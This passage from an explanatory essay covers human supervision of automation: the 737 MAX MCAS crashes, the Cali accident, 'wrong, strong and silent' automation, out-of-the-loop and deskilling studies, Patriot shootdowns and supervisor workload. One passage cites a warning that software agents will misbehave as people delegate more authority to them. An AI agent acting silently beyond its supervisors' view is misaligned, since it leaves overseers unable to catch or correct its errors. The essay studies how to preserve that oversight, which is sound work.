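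The captain moved the switches to CUTOUT, moved them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again. From this the crew could tell that the trim system was at fault, even though they had never heard of MCAS. This supports Boeing's argument that pilots did not need to know the cause. But the crew needed several inputs, and a third pilot who did not have to fly the aircraft, to get that far. Afterwards, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to the engineers but not the use of the cutout, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

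The crew of Lion Air 610 took off in the same aircraft the next day. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which suggests that the crew was giving much of its attention to the disagreeing instruments. After two MCAS inputs, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS did not operate with the flaps extended, so the problem stopped, but the crew had no reason to connect this with the flaps. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS made more than 20 inputs in six minutes. The crew trimmed back every time, but not fully after the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

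This crew had plenty of time under the time-budget inequality, because the cutout takes seconds to use and they had several minutes. But they had to interrupt any attempt at diagnosis every 18 seconds to trim the aircraft again, and each correction worked well enough to make the problem look manageable. They needed to recognise that the separate inputs were one continuing fault, and faster reactions would not have helped them much.

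The crew of Ethiopian 302 had more guidance than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that linked a false angle-of-attack reading to repeated nose-down trim. The FAA told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. Shortly after take-off, the captain's sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the first officer's. The stick shaker started and the instruments disagreed. When the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of that movement. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. He reversed all of the second movement, but the remainder of the first still held the nose down. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they then used them.

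The cutout worked as Boeing designed it and stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But it also disconnected the electric motor, which was the easiest way to move the stabiliser back.

### Why the crew could not trim by hand

According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim manually and said within seconds that it was not working. The trim wheel moves the stabiliser through cables, so a pilot turning it works against the force of the air on the tail. That force grows with speed, and pulling back on the column increases it further because the elevator then pushes the tail down. The crew could not let go of the column to reduce the force, because they were pulling on it to keep the aircraft level.

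Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee and a pilot, said at its 2019 hearing that the crew had never reduced thrust from its take-off setting and had flown well beyond the aircraft's maximum certified speed. He compared turning the trim wheel at that speed to opening a car door at 70 miles an hour.

The House committee reports that when Indonesian investigators tested MCAS in a simulator, the control column became "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter. Although this result concerns the column rather than the wheel, it suggests how quickly an uncorrected fault could exceed a pilot's strength. It also undermines Boeing's assumption that a second activation was no worse than the first.

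The order of the steps mattered too. A note in the FAA's directive said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches to CUTOUT. It did not say they had to, or that trimming by hand might be impossible if they didn't. A crew could therefore carry out the steps promptly and still end up with an aircraft that was very hard to recover.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight data show two very short nose-up inputs from the electric trim. Someone had apparently switched the trim motor back on, contrary to the directive. This restored electric trim but also reconnected MCAS, which moved the stabiliser nose-down five seconds later. Longer inputs would have brought the nose up further and kept MCAS from acting while they lasted, but the crew did not make them, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

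### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report in December 2022 and blamed "uncommanded" inputs from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that these inputs were part of the cause but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy also complained that the Ethiopians had released the final report without letting the board review it, though international rules require such a review. The board had commented only on an earlier draft.

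In those comments, which Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the situation properly under the procedures in place at the time. A good deal of evidence supports this. The crew had the directive, but they left the thrust high, used the cutout before the aircraft was back in trim, and seem to have reversed the cutout later. Changing any of these actions would have improved their chances.

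Ethiopia's transport minister said soon after the accident that the crew had repeatedly followed the manufacturer's procedures. The Ethiopian side can also point to the limits of the guidance pilots had been given. After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training, Aviation Week notes. The directive listed nine possible signs of the fault but did not mention MCAS. FAA officials had removed the name from a draft because they thought an unfamiliar system might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people understand complex systems, told the House committee that the list did not help pilots enough in diagnosing the fault. She also said the signs differed so much from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser that they slowed pilots down.

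Both sides can be right about the facts. The NTSB showed that the right sequence of actions would have saved the aircraft, but not that most crews would have found it within six minutes of take-off with the stick shaker running. Of the three crews that faced the fault, only the one with an extra pilot survived. The board itself had written in 2019 that none of the three had responded as Boeing assumed, and that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The crew's mistakes therefore belong in an account of the accident, but they do little to justify the assumptions behind the certification.

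### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser beyond the point where the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. A single faulty sensor should therefore no longer start a sequence that the crew has to stop within seconds.

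The FAA also rewrote the runaway stabiliser procedure and required simulator training. Pilots must now control the aircraft's speed and use electric trim to reduce the force on the column before using the cutout. According to the procedure, flying more slowly makes the trim wheel easier to turn, and both pilots can turn it together. These steps address what went wrong on Ethiopian 302, though a longer procedure gives a busy crew more to remember. The European regulator, which cleared the aircraft in January 2021, also allowed crews to silence a stick shaker triggered by a false reading.

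Changing the assumptions for other aircraft has been harder. The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond to it correctly, and to check aircraft already in service for the same weakness. It also asked for a validated method for testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once.

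In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. Two years later, Congress exempted the two remaining MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a deadline for more modern cockpit alerting. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and to extend both to MAX aircraft already in service. In August 2024, the FAA issued a broader rule on how manufacturers assess system failures, with tighter limits on faults that can stay hidden until a second one occurs.

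Neither the 2020 law nor the 2024 rule replaces four seconds with another number. A single number would probably be a mistake, because how quickly pilots respond depends on what else the fault does in the cockpit. A more informative test is to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, reproduce every alert the fault would cause, and see whether even the slowest crews recover.

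## Seeing what the system is doing

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can use it all trying to work out what the machine is doing. *Observability* is how easily the supervisor can tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The supervisor also needs to know whether the system is near its limits. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists questions that help a person decide how far to trust an automated system, including whether the system is getting good data, whether it is within its "programmed envelope" (the conditions its designers prepared it for), and whether its actions will meet the person's goals.

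A system can operate outside the conditions it was designed for without any sign of malfunction. If the accounts software treats every amount as pounds, it will turn an invoice for 19,000 yen into a payment of £19,000. Nothing in the software has broken, so a screen that reports only faults will show none.

A person can also have the data on a screen without understanding it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's definition of *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The clerk may see a payment of £19,000 in the queue without realising that this supplier usually charges a tenth of that, or that the money will leave at four o'clock. Knight's staff likewise had the data in their 97 emails but did not understand it.

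### Automation surprises in the cockpit

An *automation surprise* happens when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises among pilots of the highly automated airliners that entered service from the 1980s onward. One frequent cause was *mode confusion*, in which the pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, so an input has a different effect from the one the pilot intended. Some modes changed without a direct command from the pilot, so a pilot who remembered every button press could still be wrong about the current mode.

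In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley gives a possible example from the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down nearly four times as fast as the crew intended.

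Endsley describes another accident in more detail. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The first officer was flying, while the captain talked to air traffic control and programmed the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a route.

1. The controllers at Cali had no radar. The pilots took a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly and entered this into the computer, which dropped an intermediate point, Tulua, from the route.
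2. The controller offered a different runway and approach. The crew accepted, which meant finding new charts and reprogramming the route during the descent.
3. The captain asked to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, and the controller agreed. The chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so the crew entered R.
4. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali.
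5. More than a minute passed before the crew noticed that they were off course. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened.
6. They turned back towards Cali, still descending, until the ground proximity warning sounded.

The computer was in the mode the crew had chosen but was steering toward the wrong place, so this was not strictly mode confusion. It accurately displayed the route they had entered, which made the route look trustworthy. To check it, they had to use a paper chart that named some points differently. They knew their altitude, but the display did not show the terrain, so they could not see how close the mountains were. They noticed and corrected the sideways error, but Endsley finds no sign that they understood the vertical danger.

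The crew could have taken over and flown by hand at any time. Endsley asks when pilots should give up trying to make the automation work, which is hard to judge while they still think one more correction will fix it. A better display would have helped the crew decide, but it would not have removed the time pressure of a late runway change.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Woods (2025) warns that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that the consequences will grow with the agents' capabilities. The warning builds on an account of wrong, strong and silent automation that Woods developed with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

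In this account, automation is *wrong* when its model of the world does not match the world it is in. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about such literal-minded machines in 1950. Their actions are consistent with their model, so an engineer who examines only the software may find nothing wrong. Automation is *strong* when it has the authority to act on that mistaken model, perhaps repeatedly or with more force than the supervisor can counter. It is *silent* when it gives the supervisor little sign of what it is doing or how its configuration has changed. Clumsy controls for redirecting the automation add to the danger.

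MCAS on the 737 MAX was wrong, strong and silent in this sense. Dekker and Woods argue that the automated system failed, because it includes the sensors, alerts and controls as well as the software. They were answering people who defended MCAS on the grounds that its software had worked as designed.

The software gives no warning partly because it cannot detect the mismatch between its model and the world. A low-confidence alert would not stop the £19,000 payment if the software had misread the decimal point with high confidence. To find the error, the clerk needs to see what the software took as its input, preferably beside the original invoice.

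This pattern is easier to see after an accident than to prevent. Few designers intend to make a system silent, and showing the supervisor every input would hide the important ones. Dekker and Woods recommend treating wrong, strong and silent behaviour as a major failure mode in risk analysis and testing. A test team can then feed a system false inputs and check whether its supervisors notice.

### Out of the loop

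Even with a good display, people who supervise a task they no longer perform can lose awareness and readiness, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The phrase can mislead because a loop can carry information or control. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that research on this problem is mainly about the information loop, whereas an engineer's control loop also needs a path for the person's response to reach the machine. A supervisor with a working stop button can therefore still be out of the information loop.

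The National Academies attribute the problem to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system, and lower engagement when the system does more of the work. Better displays mainly improve the feedback. Engagement is harder to restore, because people watching a machine choose don't have to think about the situation as they would if they chose each action themselves.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, gave participants anything from no help to full automation. Then it failed, and they had to make the decisions themselves. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Participants under full automation had not simply looked away, since they still perceived the basic facts, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely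 reason was the shift from active to passive processing.

The largest synthesis of such experiments, a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, found a similar trade-off. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they call the trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the automation works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

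The meta-analysis divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered more stages, covered later ones, or did more within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A value of −1 means the outcome fell every time automation rose.

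| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These correlations measure how consistently the outcomes rise or fall, not by how much, so they do not mean that performance after a failure was 34% worse. Some experiments also differed from the averages. Four found no effect of automation on situation awareness, and two found an improvement.

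The largest change seemed to come when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks. The result is plausible, because people who still choose the action have to keep working out what is happening. But leaving the choice to the supervisor would give up some of the improvement in routine performance, which is usually why the organisation bought the automation.

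Most participants in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews working through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness rose.

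Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The failure was a valve that did not close, while the automated procedure system kept working. The study had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. It measured awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were, not what their current values were. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse with more automation.

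The objection about the valve is weaker than the others. Supervisors often have to deal with an equipment fault while the automation carries on, so testing that situation is useful. But eight crews and an indirect measure of awareness cannot show that experts are immune, and Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open for complex work. The evidence that automation can take people out of the loop is fairly strong, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is among experienced staff.

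### Whether explanations help

Designers often respond to these problems by having the system explain itself. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes such explanations from transparency, which covers what the system is doing now and will do next. Explanations are mainly about what it has already done and help people learn how it works. A pilot whose aircraft has just turned the wrong way needs to know where it is going before learning how the computer chose the route. The National Academies add that transparency helps only when a person is paying attention to the system, so neither kind of information will help a clerk who is not looking at the screen.

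Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

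In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes did make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations were most useful when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to check. Mazes suit this well because following a line is much quicker than finding the way.

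The clerk faces a similar calculation. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and each mistake takes 480 minutes to sort out. A check that always finds the error then saves an average of about 29 seconds per payment. A three-minute check of every payment takes more time than it saves, but a ten-second check is worthwhile. An explanation that shows the amount beside the relevant part of the invoice could make the ten-second check possible. Stating that "the amount matches the invoice" would not help, because it repeats the misreading that caused the error.

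Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, in general, an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A single highlighted figure can be enough by this standard, even where a full account of the machine's reasoning would be worthless. The same test applies to the logs and reasoning traces of AI agents. Results vary so much between tasks because answers differ in how easily a person can verify them. A person can check a route or a sum, but no explanation lets a loan officer verify today that a borrower will repay in five years.

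Even an easy check helps only people who are willing to act on it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that is easy to get, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the invoice beside the payment should help with the weak form, since the clerk no longer has to look for it. But a better display would give no new information to a clerk who sees the misplaced decimal point and still assumes that the software must be right.

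## Keeping the skill to take over

A supervisor may see what a machine is doing wrong and still lack the skill to put it right. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation itself can cause this. Her argument was mainly about industrial plants:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
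2. The operator keeps whatever is left, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong.
3. Handling the unusual takes practised control and a good knowledge of the process. Operators used to get both by running the process every day.
4. Automation takes over that daily work, so the operator's skills fade.
5. A takeover usually comes when the process is already behaving abnormally, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation did.

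Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument covers three losses. One is manual skill, especially the fine judgement of how far and when to move a control. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects and makes the process swing, then cannot tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

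Another is diagnostic skill, which depends on knowing how the process behaves. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.

The last is the chance for newcomers to learn either skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. An accounts clerk who processed invoices for ten years before the software arrived can refresh old knowledge, but a clerk hired afterwards would have to learn the work for the first time.

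### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average, and all had trained thoroughly in flying by hand on basic instruments. Only two said they still practised this at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director shows the pilot which control inputs to make.)

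The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skill. While flying the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses and missed four speeds. Neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference during the arrival and approach. Speed control was worse in the busy climb after an abandoned approach, when pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

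Navigation was much weaker. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

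The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

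With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault, but they had more difficulty identifying them and responding in time. When the first stall warning came, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They cite a 1971 experiment that did measure skill loss, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills declined significantly. The 2014 test was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the copilot was told not to point out problems.

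Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their diagnostic skill by mentally following what the automation does. That may be right, but pilots with weaker skills may also find the flight harder to follow, which could explain the same correlations.

### Endoscopists working without AI

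In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others.

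The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison. Detection also fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had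 been partly luck.

Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. This could be because they had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or because the patients were different. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

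It is also unclear whether the endoscopists lost skill or changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. But the doctors' experience also makes it harder to believe that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and that kind of habit might be quick to reverse.

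Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, replied that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part, and that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating a hypothesis rather than a definite conclusion.

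A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
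|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

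Other evidence is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees taught with AI later performed better, though they studied only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. This research gives hospitals a reason to monitor unaided performance but does not establish that AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors.

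### Learning a skill with AI help

The evidence on newcomers is somewhat stronger because it includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher.

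Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided programmers learned more partly because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Bainbridge thought automation would remove this kind of practice.

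How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who generated code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. But the groups were tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect the kind of person who chose each one. The trial also tested people straight after a short task, so it cannot show whether they would catch up over months of work or whether AI erodes skills people already have.

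Other studies point in a similar direction, though they don't repeat the trial. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final phase, but they may have asked because they were already struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing their own work improved more slowly, except for those linked to elite contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in repeated experiments, people do better work with AI while their unaided ability stays flat or declines, though the results depend heavily on how they use it. The paper says that nobody yet measures this at scale, and it does not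 claim that a widespread loss has been proved.

### Patriot crews trained in drills

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when supervisors have a right to intervene but little training in when to use it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at a target unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine hit ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft (a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18), killing three people.

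John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated what led to these mistakes. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how operators had gone from controlling air defence systems to supervising them. Their training did not change to match. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgement. Patriot's culture stressed "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking, but the Army did not teach operators this.

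Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how the second mistake happened. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could double-check targets before the system fired. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

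The board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and probably did not know they had fired on an aircraft. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. We cannot tell from two shootdowns how much difference better training would have made, since the crews were also working with false information. But the case shows that Bainbridge's problem can also arise when operators never learned the skill in the first place. The Army had cut training and the experience level of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, so many operators may never have acquired the judgement they needed.

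### Practice, simulators and rotation

The most direct way to keep the skill is to schedule manual practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and some operators might welcome it. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control.

Practice has to exercise the skill that is fading. The pilot studies suggest that well-learned hand skills need only occasional practice, while navigation and diagnosis need it more often. A pilot who hand-flies while following a flight director gets little practice at navigation or diagnosis. Casner and colleagues recommend more cognitive practice but did not test a schedule. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. Its endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period,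 and if AI caused the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

Manual practice also means giving up the machine's help for a while. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per hundred when they used AI, so they could miss some of those polyps when practicing without it. AI made no clear difference for the experienced doctors, and practicing without it would do their patients little harm. Employers may have to enforce manual practice. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's programming trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

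Simulators let people practise rare failures without endangering anyone. But the seven pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three faults than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot training include "unbriefed surprises". *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module built and validated to train this kind of decision-making. The Army added misclassified targets to its courses, but Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

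Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, such as how to solve problems with the information available. Cross-checking instruments is one example. All five pilots who failed to cross-check the faulty altimeter strayed from their altitude, compared with seven of the 11 who did check, so the strategy may help but is far from sufficient. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but training fast reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. Both kinds of training take staff away from their normal work, and someone has to keep devising new surprises for them.

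Rotation means alternating between doing the work and supervising it. The closest thing to a test is the Polish centres' use of alternating days, and the results give little support for switching that often. If the loss is a temporary habit, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, longer periods of unaided work might help more, but their trial did not test this. An organisation also has to keep enough manual work to rotate people through, and each change of role takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. Moving people too often can also do harm. Hawley complained that the Army transferred Patriot crews before they became truly proficient.

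For newcomers, when they work unaided may matter more than how often. The programming trial supports having them do some of the work themselves before they supervise a machine that does it. The employer then pays for slower work from the people AI may help most, as it did in Norway.

### When stopping is enough

A supervisor who only has to stop the machine needs much less manual skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A person can do the job if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight cannot wait, so its pilots must be able to fly it.

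Stopping may still take diagnostic skill, depending on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. If the accounts clerk can hold a payment for an hour without harm, a vague suspicion is reason enough, and even a new clerk can use the button well. A Patriot operator could halt an engagement without any skill at the controls, but halting the wrong one might let a ballistic missile through. So the operator needed the judgement to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, which the drills did not teach.

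The work also has to continue after the stop. If the company switches off its payment software for a week, it needs clerks who know how to process invoices by hand, unless it has another way to pay its suppliers, such as a second system, or the suppliers can wait.

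## Workload and spare attention

A skilled supervisor with a clear display still has to be free when a problem arises. Suppose the accounts clerk has to check 54 payments an hour and each check takes 60 seconds on average. On average, this leaves the clerk six spare minutes an hour, but payments arrive unevenly. If five arrive together, the last one waits about four minutes, and the clerk cannot use earlier quiet minutes to shorten that wait.

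*Utilisation* is the share of a supervisor's time that required work takes up, so the clerk's is 90%. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean time to clear a case = review time / (1 − utilisation).

The time to clear a case runs from its arrival to the end of the check. In this model, the share of cases that take longer than a time budget *b* is e^(−*b*/*T*), where *T* is the mean clearing time. The last column of the table assumes the clerk has five minutes to stop a payment.

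| Payments an hour | Utilisation | Mean time to clear | Too late for a 5-minute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 min | 8% |
| 40 | 67% | 3 min | 19% |
| 48 | 80% | 5 min | 37% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 min | 61% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 min | 78% |

Raising a clerk's load from 40 payments an hour to 54 increases the work by 35% but more than triples the time to clear each payment. Cutting the load from 54 to 48 halves that time.

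The formula assumes that one person takes cases in order of arrival, that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that none leaves the queue unchecked. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every check took exactly 60 seconds, the average wait would halve, and the clerk with 54 payments an hour would clear each one an average of 5.5 minutes after it arrived. Payments that arrive in batches would make the wait longer. The formula describes a queue that has had time to settle. Settling takes hours at 90% utilisation, so a trial on a quiet morning can make the workload look safe.

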